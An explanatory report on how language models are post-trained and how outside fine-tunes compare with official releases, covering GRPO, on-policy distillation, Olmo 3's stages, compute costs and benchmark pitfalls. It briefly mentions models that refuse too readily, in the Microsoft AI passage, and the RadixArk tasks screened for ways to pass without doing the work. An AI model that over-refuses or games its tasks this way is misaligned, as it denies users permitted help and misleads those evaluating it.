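Training Olmo to copy the large model's answers made it worse, probably because it had already trained on better ones. Training it to prefer those answers to the small model's still improved it. The team's first attempt to modernise its older preference data failed because the chosen and rejected answers were too similar in quality. They had used better models to write the answers, which improved the rejected ones too. They fixed this by including weak models and always rejecting the worst answer.

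### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

For some tasks a program can check the answer, so nobody has to rank responses. Olmo 3's maths verifier uses algebra software to compare the model's result with a reference answer. The programming verifier runs the model's code on test cases, and a third verifier checks whether a reply obeys constraints in the prompt, such as a required number of words. Olmo 3's developers also included ordinary chat, where another language model grades the reply from 0 to 1. This grading is closer to InstructGPT's reward model than to verification.

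The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same question several times, and the *advantage* of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

With four attempts at each of two questions, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the results could look like this:

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
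|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question, reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard question, advantage | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Easy question, reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Easy question, advantage | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

Training makes every token of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it's negative. A rare success on a hard question therefore has more effect on training than another success on an easy one. The group average replaces PPO's value model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes the previous generation of Olmo, reports that switching to GRPO also removed the largest model's need for a reward model at this stage.

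The original GRPO also divides the advantages by their standard deviation. The Olmo 3 team dropped this division because it inflates the advantages on questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right.

If all four attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Olmo's software discards such groups and draws new questions until the batch is full. This suggests a limit to the method, since a model that never produces a correct answer has nothing to reinforce. The Olmo team observed that a base model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts was roughly the upper limit of what reinforcement learning could achieve. That fits the idea that post-training mostly makes existing abilities reliable. However, DPO raised the share of AIME problems that the 7B Think model solved at least once in 32 attempts, so the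 later stages may add something beyond reliability.

Most of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each for the 32B Think model. Twenty machines generated them while eight did the training, and those eight still spent three quarters of their time waiting.

### On-policy distillation

Reinforcement learning gives one number for an entire attempt. In the pastry problem from the previous section, the only mistake was one digit of the total, an 8 instead of a 6. A verifier would mark the whole solution wrong, and training would make the correct steps less likely along with the wrong digit.

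*On-policy distillation* gives feedback on each token. The student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each of those tokens. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes this as a one-line change to GRPO, which replaces the group-relative advantage with

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

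where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. Suppose the student gave the wrong digit 8 a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01. The advantage is then −4.1. For a digit in a correct subtotal, with 0.90 from the student and 0.95 from the teacher, it is +0.05. Nearly all the pressure falls on the actual mistake.

Ordinary distillation, as in Alpaca, trains the student model on text written by the teacher model. The student therefore gets no practice at continuing its own partial, sometimes faulty answers, as it must when in use. On-policy distillation provides that practice by training the student on answers it generates itself.

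A student model trained only to imitate its teacher will have trouble surpassing it. For its MiMo-V2.5 model, the Chinese company Xiaomi addresses this by adding a second advantage based on whether the final answer was right. It also uses a frozen copy of the student as one of the teachers, for prompts where the others would push the student toward unfamiliar outputs.

The teacher can supply more than the probability it assigns to the token the student picked. *Micius-Flash* (2026) compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position and groups all other tokens together. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4 uses all tokens and more than ten teachers.

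### How the recipe changed

Lambert divides the history into four periods, and says the recipe has changed more in the last year than in the three before it:

| Year | Example | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT | Instruction tuning, reward model, reinforcement learning |
| 2024 | Llama 3, Tülu 3 | The same plan with more stages; reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards joins it |
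| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Instruction tuning on reasoning, reinforcement learning, tuning on the model's best answers, more reinforcement learning |
| 2026 | MiMo-V2-Flash | Instruction tuning, separate training of specialists, on-policy distillation into one model |

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without instruction tuning. It then used R1-Zero to provide the initial reasoning behaviour for the full R1. In R1's third stage, called rejection sampling, the model writes many answers, and the developers discard the bad ones and train the model on the rest. Reinforcement learning had been a small final step in training most earlier chat models, but from R1 on it was the main part.

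When one model is trained on everything at once, gains in one area can cause losses in another. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Xiaomi addressed this problem in a model with 309 billion weights. After general instruction tuning, the developers train separate expert models for different domains, mostly with reinforcement learning. The final model then writes answers in every domain and learns from the matching expert's token-by-token corrections, as well as from a reward for correct final results. Lambert says that DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models also use this technique.

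This makes a current official release harder to imitate than one from 2023, because an outsider has to produce several strong models before beginning the last stage.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Most companies publish only an outline of their post-training. The Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for Olmo 3, which mixes the 2024 recipe with the heavier reinforcement learning of 2025. The 7B Instruct model went through these stages:

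| Stage | Examples | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning with long written-out reasoning | 2.27 million | Mostly QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1 |
| Instruction tuning with direct answers | 2.15 million | Largely GPT-4.1 and other models |
| DPO | 260,000 pairs | Stronger and weaker models |
| Reinforcement learning | 172,000 prompts | Olmo 3 itself |

The first row is surprising for a model that answers without visible reasoning. The developers found that starting from the instruction-tuned Think model raised the average score of an intermediate Instruct version from 44.5 to 47.8, and the answers stayed short. This starting point also makes the model more expensive to train. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a sister model with nearly the same recipe, reports 45.4 billion tokens of reasoning data for Olmo 3, against 3.4 billion for the direct answers. By the formula used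 earlier, one pass over the reasoning data takes about 1,300 GPU-hours and costs $3,300 to $4,000. The earlier estimate of under $300 therefore covers only a small part of this model's instruction tuning.

Until the last stage, most of the training text comes from other models, as it did for Alpaca, but the Olmo team put much more effort into cleaning it. They ran generated programs against test cases and checked replies against the constraints in the prompts. They cut reasoning that broke off or repeated itself, along with answers that mentioned other AI developers. They also removed examples that overlapped heavily with the benchmark questions.

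These are some of the 7B Instruct model's scores after each stage, in per cent:

| Test | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 51.0 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
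| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, judged by AI) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

The two later stages greatly improved the model's maths but barely improved its knowledge, as one would expect if facts come from pretraining. DPO doubled the win rate on AlpacaEval. Reinforcement learning then lowered that win rate slightly and took the PopQA score below where it had started. Someone who wants a chatbot for casual questions might reasonably prefer the DPO model in the middle column.

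DPO tends to make answers longer, because both AI judges and large models favour length. To counter this, the developers limited the difference in length between the two answers in each chat pair to 100 tokens, even though this lowered scores on some maths tests. They applied reinforcement learning to two DPO versions, one with the best average score and one that seemed nicer to talk to. They chose the final model by average score, length of answers and what they call a "vibe test".

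The report gives compute figures for the 32B Think model instead. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, though it rarely used all of them. For instruction tuning, the team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. This used about 37,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $74,000 at the team's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. The DPO runs needed 18 hours but took days to finish because the cluster was unstable. Reinforcement learning took another five days, including at least one lost to crashes.

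After the release, the team continued reinforcement learning for 21 more days on 224 GPUs, which works out to about $226,000. The score on IFBench, a harder test of following instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and the AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1. The AlpacaEval score fell by five points. Scores were still rising when the team stopped for lack of compute.

### Dead ends and missing data

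The actual work of post-training is messier than the orderly stages in the Olmo 3 tables. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project funded by a non-profit, post-trained its Snowball model, which has 67 billion weights and uses about 2 billion of them for each token. The project produced more than 100 post-trained versions and recorded the data, code and reasons behind each one. The family tree of the version it released in October 2026 has 14 models and 15 connections. The steps between models were instruction tuning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a variant of preference tuning that targets a single token, and merging, which averages the weights of several models.

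Feuer compares the process to a hedge maze. Each generation was better overall than the last, but most versions got worse on some tests. The result, Snowball, is about as good as GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Snowball's average rank across the tests was 8.13 and GPT-OSS's was 8.93, where lower is better, but a difference below 4.14 could be chance. Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. That gap also reflects the base model and the budget, so post-training alone doesn't explain it. Snowball's makers set the evaluation policy themselves, though they published it in full.

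Part of the difficulty is a shortage of data. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, points out that pretraining needs documents, which people had already put online for other reasons, whereas reinforcement learning needs tasks. Each task requires an environment the model can act in, tools, a stated goal and a grader, and it has to restart from exactly the same point every time. Almost nobody produces these tasks as a by-product of other work, though programmers do to some extent.

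Even with software, most of the raw material is useless. Hall traces what happened to SWE-bench, a test of repairing real programs, whose tasks have the same structure as training tasks:

| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Proposed code changes in 12 Python projects | over 90,000 |
| Accepted changes linked to a reported issue and a test | 11,407 |
| Changes that researchers could turn into a working task | 2,294 |

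OpenAI then hired 93 experienced programmers to review 1,699 of these tasks. They flagged more than two thirds for vague instructions, unfair tests or other serious problems, and OpenAI kept 500. A later audit found that about a sixth of those were broken too.

This helps explain why the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 is mostly maths problems, short programs and checkable instructions, which are cheap to grade. According to Feuer, other new AI companies buy private datasets from brokers and hire large engineering teams. An individual with a rented GPU can't do either.

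### Post-training's share of compute

The largest companies now seem to spend more computing power on post-training than on pretraining. Lambert shows an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined:

| Share of compute | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training and reinforcement learning | 5% | 55% |

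These numbers are uncertain. Neither company publishes such a breakdown, the figures for later quarters are projections, and Lambert took the chart from a news site, OfficeChai. Pretraining may also have shrunk less than its falling share suggests, or even grown, because the total grew so much. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

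There is much better evidence for the direction of the change. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI got better returns from post-training and focused on it. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of progress therefore came from post-training alone. Other companies, Google especially, still gained a lot from larger pretraining runs during that time.

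The 55% covers more than the post-training of one released model. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small part of research spending at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the post-training compute probably goes into experiments and abandoned versions, like Snowball's hundred variants but on a vastly larger scale.

Longer tasks account for some of the growth. Lambert cites a production run at Microsoft AI in which the median attempt took 7 minutes for maths and science problems, but 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering. For comparison, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, including the three extra weeks, took roughly 15% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B.

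### What a release covers besides benchmark scores

A company that publishes an assistant has to expect all kinds of users, so the training data must cover many things that a hobbyist can ignore. The data for Olmo 3 7B Instruct gives an idea of the scale:

- About 110,000 of the instruction-tuning examples concern safety, such as harmful requests and attempts to trick the model into answering them. Another 27,000 preference pairs come from the same sources.
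- Around 228,000 examples teach the model to use tools. In 29,000 of them, GPT models worked with a real search engine or a database of scientific papers. For most of the rest, a language model invented the user, the tool's responses and the assistant's side, which is far cheaper.
- The multilingual Aya collection supplies 100,000 examples.
- For long conversations there are 10,000 preference pairs with several turns. The two versions differ only in the last reply, so it's clear which reply the preference refers to.

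These goals compete. In small trial runs on the older OLMo 2, adding safety data to a basic mix lowered the score on a programming test from 23.2 to 14.0. Adding data on precise instructions raised the IFEval score from 61.7 to 74.1 but lowered the programming score to 14.6. Adding real user conversations more than tripled the AlpacaEval score and left the programming score unchanged. Some of these changes will be noise, but a developer still has to run dozens of such trials to find a mixture that works well for all the goals.

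Developers also need to balance safety with helpfulness, because a model that refuses too readily is less useful. Microsoft AI (2026) calls this a key technical challenge for its MAI-Thinking-1 model. The company built internal safety tests, trained for safety and helpfulness together during reinforcement learning, and had testers try to make the model misbehave throughout the process, a practice called *red-teaming*.

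Developers also publish test results. Microsoft AI's results cover science and maths, programming, knowledge, instruction following, long inputs, safety, health and tool use. The Olmo team also measured how much a model's scores vary between runs of the same test. The standard deviation was 0.2 points on MMLU and 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, so a fine-tune that beats its parent by one point on GPQA may not be any better.

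## How good are quick fine-tunes made outside the developer?

Quick fine-tunes can be about as pleasant to chat with as official releases, but they usually do worse at maths, programming and following precise instructions. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a model of the same size that outsiders had tuned on a dataset called Magpie. The Magpie model scored 49.0 to Meta's 24.2 on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI model judges chat answers, but 5.1 to Meta's 42.5 on MATH, a test of competition maths.

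Someone who published only one of these results could make the fine-tune look twice as good as the official release, or an eighth as good. It helps to know how the models were compared before believing a claim about a fine-tune.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both models should start from the same base model, because otherwise the result mostly reflects pretraining. Lambert and colleagues showed how much this matters by tuning four base models on the same instruction data:

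| Base model | MATH score after tuning |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 |

Switching from Llama to a Qwen model of similar size added 18 points, with no improvement in the tuning at all.

The two models should also get the same questions and instructions, each in the chat template it trained with. On a test called DeepMind Mathematics, Lambert and colleagues tried two ways of asking. One put worked examples in the prompt, and the other explained the task and asked for reasoning before the answer:

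| Model | Worked examples | Explanation and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 20.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B tuned on the older Tülu 2 data | 21.7 | 13.6 |

The fine-tune wins narrowly with one prompt and loses by 26 points with the other. Scores also depend on the rule for finding the answer in the output. On MATH, accepting answers in several formats instead of one raised some scores by up to 10 points.

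The test questions must not be in the training data. This is hard to ensure because open datasets contain material from each other and from benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues counted a test question as leaked if more than half of its tokens fell within runs of eight tokens that also appeared in a single training example. They had to remove 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, an open maths dataset, because it overlapped with the MATH benchmark.

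A developer can also overfit to a test without any of its questions leaking into the training data, by trying dozens of data mixtures and keeping whichever scores best. To catch this, the Tülu team set aside a second group of tests and didn't look at those scores until the models were finished.

Finally, a comparison needs narrow tests of the job the model was tuned for, and broad ones to detect forgetting.

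### AI judges like long answers

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 requests, and a GPT-4 model chooses between two answers to each. It tends to prefer the longer one. A *length-controlled win rate* tries to estimate what would happen if both answers were equally long. In simplified form, it assumes that the judge picks the tested model with probability

$$P = \sigma(q + \lambda d)$$

where $d$ is the difference in length, $\lambda$ is the judge's taste for length, $q$ is everything else, and $\sigma$ is the function from the reward model in the previous section. A program fits $q$ and $\lambda$ to all the comparisons, then sets $d$ to zero. The full version also allows for how difficult each request is.

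Correcting for length can reverse a result. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tuned the base version of Qwen1.5 7B on their own data and compared the result with Alibaba's official chat model. Their fine-tune won 58.5% of the comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate was 46.3%. In the formula, its longer answers contributed about 0.5 and everything else about −0.15.

The length correction doesn't adjust for other features of style that can sway a judge, such as a confident tone, a numbered list or a friendly opening. In an extreme case, described earlier, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-tuned model to one that got three times as many maths problems right.

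### The 2023 claims of parity with ChatGPT

The best-known dispute about quick fine-tunes began when LMSYS released Vicuna in March 2023 and claimed it had about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. In May, Guanaco's developers reported that their largest model reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance. Both figures came from GPT-4's grading of answers to the same 80 questions.

A percentage like this sounds more impressive than it is. GPT-4 scored each answer out of 10, and the percentage is one model's total divided by the other's. If ChatGPT got 9 on every question and its rival got 8, the rival would have "89% of the quality" even though it lost every comparison.

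In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested the idea behind Vicuna more carefully. They collected around 50,000 ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset, and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. They tuned GPT-2 and two Llama models on various amounts of this text, up to 150 million tokens.

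About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern. Gudibande and colleagues write that the quality surprised them at first.

Then they looked at what the models had learned. To measure style, they compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's. The last column compares ChatGPT with itself, using a second answer to the same request:

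| | Llama, untuned | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

By these measures the imitation is nearly perfect. Knowledge was another matter. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, where ChatGPT scored 31:

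| Training data | Llama 7B | Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| The broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

Training on ChatGPT's conversations made the models worse at factual questions. In one example, someone asks how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. The imitation model's answer has an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, just like ChatGPT's, but almost everything in it is wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject is unlikely to notice the errors.

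The fall from 20 to 15 probably exaggerates the loss of knowledge. The test counts only exact matches, so a chatty answer can contain the right name and still score zero. For the same reason, some of the gain from the 6,000 short questions may come from learning to answer in a few words. But even with a generous allowance for these effects, the imitation models don't have more knowledge than their base models.

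Guanaco's training conversations came from volunteers, so it didn't learn to imitate ChatGPT directly. The study didn't test Guanaco, but the doubts about judges also apply to its 99.3% score.

The study also compared models built on unequal base models, since ChatGPT's was much stronger than Llama 13B. Gudibande and colleagues found that larger base models steadily improved results, while more imitation data hardly helped. They conclude that tuning can't close a gap between base models, but that two groups with equally good base models could easily copy each other's behaviour. If so, an outsider who tunes Meta's own base model ought to get much closer to Meta's official release.

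### Results on the same base model

Several outside teams have fine-tuned developers' base models. In *Infinity Instruct*, Li, Du and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 3.1 and other base models on a huge collection of open and generated examples. The Tülu team at the Allen Institute for AI trained Llama 3.1 with instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Nous Research's models, which are built on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 and can optionally write out their reasoning.

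| Fine-tune and official rival | Training data | Compute | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie, against Llama 3 8B Instruct | 300,000 conversations | 614 A100-hours to generate a million examples; training not listed | AlpacaEval 2 and two commonsense tests | Arena-Hard, GSM8K, MMLU and two others, with a tie on TruthfulQA |
| Infinity-Instruct, against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.9 million examples | Not listed | All nine tests | None |
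| Tülu 3 8B, against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 939,000 examples, plus preference pairs and 30,000 prompts with checkable answers | About 800 H100-hours | 7 of 12 development tests, 1 of 7 unseen ones | MMLU, both programming tests and two others; 6 unseen tests |
| Hermes 4 14B, against Qwen3 14B | 5 million examples | 4,454 B200-hours | Fewer refusals, one reasoning test, one of emotional intelligence | 15 of 18 tests |
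| Hermes 4 405B, against Llama 3.1 405B | 5 million examples | 71,616 B200-hours | Fewer refusals, the only test with a score for both | |

Only Magpie resembles a quick fine-tune. If its conversations average 500 tokens and the model sees them twice, training takes about ten H100-hours by the formula used earlier, though the real conversations may well be longer. Tülu 3 and Hermes 4 were large efforts by full-time teams. The final runs of one Tülu model took 800 GPU-hours, which would cost only $2,000 to $2,400, but the team also had to write new datasets and test many mixtures of them. Hermes 4 trained on 192 B200 GPUs, the generation after the H100.

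To create the training data for **Magpie**, Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3 Instruct only the markers that open a user's turn. Because the model predicts the next text, it generated a plausible user request, which they then had it answer in the normal way. The data is distilled from Meta's official release, so it is less surprising that the fine-tune resembles the official model in conversation.

Its length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 was 25.1, against 22.9 for Meta's model. Each score has an uncertainty of about 1.3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On GSM8K it scored 47.9, against 71.7 for Meta's model. Adding 150,000 examples of maths, programming and reasoning raised the GSM8K score to 63.1, still well below Meta's. Preference tuning on another 100,000 prompts doubled the AlpacaEval score to 50.1, but Xu and colleagues don't list a GSM8K score for that version.

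**Infinity-Instruct** has the best results in the table, but they are also the least trustworthy. Li and colleagues report GSM8K scores of 55.2 and 67.8 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in two separate comparisons, while Lambert and colleagues measured 83.4 for the same model. The setups differ, but a gap of 28 points suggests that something went wrong with the official model's prompt or the grading of its answers. Infinity-Instruct scored 70.2, which is higher than both of Li's figures for the official model but 13 points below Lambert's.

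The tuned Llama's scores on four maths and programming tests in one comparison are identical to those of a tuned Mistral model in the other. At least one set is probably a copying mistake.

Li and colleagues selected programming examples from a large pool by looking for ones that resembled questions from HumanEval, which they then used as a test. They filtered out near-copies, but a training set chosen for its resemblance to a test will still inflate the score on that test.

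**Tülu 3** is the most careful of these comparisons, and its unseen tests turn the result around:

| Average score | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tests used during development | 65.1 | 62.9 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| 7 unseen tests | 34.2 | 36.4 | 47.2 | 51.3 |

For the 8B model, about 80% of the lead in the first row comes from AlpacaEval and the safety tests. On the other ten tests, Tülu averages 66.1 and Meta's model averages 65.6.

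On the unseen tests, Tülu beat Meta's model only on GPQA's hard science questions, at both sizes. It lost some points in maths because it often wrote answers in mathematical typesetting code that the grading program couldn't always read. Meta hasn't published its data, so it may also have used some of these tests while developing its own model. Even so, two years after Alpaca, a well-funded team with an excellent recipe had roughly matched the official release.

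The first stage, instruction tuning, is by itself a better guide to what a quick fine-tune can achieve. After training on all 939,000 examples, which took 192 GPU-hours, the 8B model averaged 60.6 on the development tests, 2.3 points below Meta's model despite a much better safety score. It scored 31.5 on MATH, compared with 42.5 for Meta's model, and 12.4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 24.2. Preference tuning then nearly closed the gap on MATH and put the model ahead of Meta's on AlpacaEval.

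Hermes 4 reports only a refusal score for Llama 3.1 Instruct, so it doesn't show how outside fine-tunes compare with Meta's release overall. Lambert and colleagues' results for its predecessor, Hermes 3, give a better idea. At 70 billion parameters, Hermes 3 averaged 68.5, against 74.1 for Llama 3.1 Instruct. At 405 billion, it averaged 73.5, against 79.0. At both sizes, Hermes 3 won only on PopQA, which tests obscure facts, and BigBenchHard, which tests reasoning.

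The comparison with Qwen3 14B is newer and more one-sided. These are some of the scores with reasoning switched on:

| Test | Hermes 4 14B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 55.4 | 77.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.5 | 61.2 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 74.8 | 91.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| EQ-Bench 3 (emotional intelligence) | 77.2 | 74.8 |

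The two models' knowledge scores are close, presumably because they share their pretraining. The gaps are in the skills that official developers now train with reinforcement learning. Nous Research also used around a thousand automatic checks, but only to select good answers for the model to copy.

The programming score would have been even lower without a second round of training. After the main training run, the 14B model reached its length limit while still reasoning on 60% of the LiveCodeBench problems. Teknium and colleagues cut its reasoning off at 30,000 tokens, added an end-of-reasoning marker, and trained the model only on that marker and the end token. The overruns almost disappeared, and the score rose from 28.6 to 42.5.

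### Starting from the official release

Many outside teams start from the official instruct model instead of the base model. They inherit the developer's preference tuning and reinforcement learning, including many skills they couldn't afford to train themselves. This makes it harder to find recent comparisons of quick fine-tunes and official releases built on the same base model. The main one from 2026 is PostTrainBench, in which AI agents do the tuning.

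A good example of the newer approach is RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026), built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The company trained it with reinforcement learning for 18 days on 144 H200 GPUs. These are the makers' own figures, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | DaisyRose-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 (long command-line tasks) | 5.6 | 12.0 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 42.2 | 46.2 |
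| SWE-Bench Pro v2 (software engineering) | 91.3 | 94.7 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 79.5 | 82.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 73.0 | 75.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 89.2 | 90.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text questions) | 33.9 | 34.3 |

The model more than doubled its score on the hardest test and scored no lower on the others. The smallest gains, including the one on GPQA, may be noise. The model still fails 88% of the time on Terminal-Bench 4.1.

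RadixArk and a partner company put a great deal of work into only 1,200 training tasks. They built thousands of candidates and ran the original Qwen model on the training tasks. They redesigned each task to bring out a specific mistake and adjusted it until the model sometimes solved it. They also looked for ways to pass without doing the work, and fixed or dropped any task that allowed it. One attempt at a task could last an hour and a half and use more than 100 tool calls.

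The run took 63,000 GPU-hours. That would cost about $160,000 to $190,000 at the H100 price used earlier, and H200s usually cost more. This is a small budget for an AI company, but more than 20,000 times the cost estimated earlier for the eight-billion-weight chat model.

Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) applies the same approach to office work. The company trained GLM-5.3 Flash, an open-weight model, with reinforcement learning on made-up tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations. Since no program can check a legal memo, an AI judge marks each answer against a list of specific conditions. Paper Instruments reports an average gain of 4.1 points on six tests of office work. On the company's own test suite, the model came within three points of Claude Opus 5.5 and cost $0.13 per task, compared with $6.96 for Opus. But most of that performance comes from GLM-5.3 Flash,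 and the company's own tests may well resemble its training tasks.

Models like these should be compared with their parent. DaisyRose's score of 94.7 on SWE-Bench Pro is only 3.4 points above Qwen's 91.3, so most of the small company's result came from the parent model.

Starting from a finished model also gives the outsider something to break. Nvidia's Nemotron 70B is a further tuning of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and Lambert and colleagues tested both:

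| Test | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Nemotron 70B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.4 | 66.1 |
| IFEval | 88.0 | 79.9 |
| GSM8K | 93.7 | 84.7 |
| PopQA | 46.4 | 36.4 |
| Average of all tests except AlpacaEval | 77.8 | 72.6 |

The chat score doubled, while 10 of the 11 other scores fell. Some of these drops may be superficial. Lambert and colleagues warn that many of the lowest scores in this comparison come from ignoring the required answer format or repeating text. Ignoring the format would still be a real fault for a program that depends on it.

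An outsider who starts from the instruct model also inherits its refusals, its manner and any test questions that leaked into its training. That is a good reason to start from the base model to build a different sort of assistant. Nous Research wanted a model that refuses less and takes on roles more readily, so starting from the base model was sensible even though the result was somewhat worse at maths.

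### Which tasks favour outsiders?

In **casual conversation**, AI judges rate outside fine-tunes as equal to official releases, and often better. This is the easiest kind of success to achieve, since a few hundred thousand good examples are enough, but it is also the weakest evidence of accuracy.

**Obscure facts** are a more surprising strength. Magpie, Tülu 3 and Hermes 3 all beat the official Llama releases on PopQA, although Tülu's lead at 70 billion weights is only 0.1 points. The outsiders are very unlikely to have taught their models more trivia than Meta did. Instead, heavy post-training may make a model less likely to guess, or worse at giving the short answers the test requires.

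Outsiders also do well on **a narrow job with its own training data**. In the ChatGPT study, training Llama 13B on 6,000 factual questions closed nearly two thirds of its gap with ChatGPT on that one test. Outsiders can also improve languages and behaviours that the official developer neglected. Infinity-Instruct raised Llama's score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, from 42.3 to 51.0, although the doubts about its other scores apply here too.

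In **competition maths, programming and general instruction following**, fine-tunes of a base model usually fall short. More data of the right kind helps, but choosing it involves trade-offs. Xu and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B on several datasets, and two of them failed in opposite ways:

| | Magpie | OpenHermes 2.5 | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 300,000 | 1 million | over 10 million |
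| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 25.1 | 12.9 | 22.9 |
| GSM8K | 47.9 | 67.0 | 71.7 |
| Average of seven knowledge and reasoning tests | 61.6 | 66.2 | 66.1 |

The models fine-tuned on each dataset matched Meta's official model on one kind of test and fell far behind it on the other. Meta's much larger programme produced a model that did well on both.

Outside teams have recently made their largest gains on **long tasks with tools**, but those teams started with an official release and had plenty of GPUs. No quick fine-tune of a base model has comparable results.

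Training for a specific test can also make a model seem to have a general skill that it lacks. The Tülu 3 data includes about 30,000 examples of precise instructions, written to cover the 25 kinds of constraint in IFEval. When Lambert and colleagues removed these along with their other generated examples, the instruction-tuned 8B model's IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6. On a new test with 52 other constraints, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence, the model scored 17.6 with the extra data and 18.0 without it.

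## How close do AI agents come to official releases in ten hours?

In March 2026, the best AI agent on the PostTrainBench benchmark tuned small base models to an average score of 23.2%, while the official instruct versions of the same models scored 51.1%. Agents have improved a great deal since then. The leaders score about 41% to 44% on a revised version of the benchmark, but the revision makes it harder to say how far they are from the official models.

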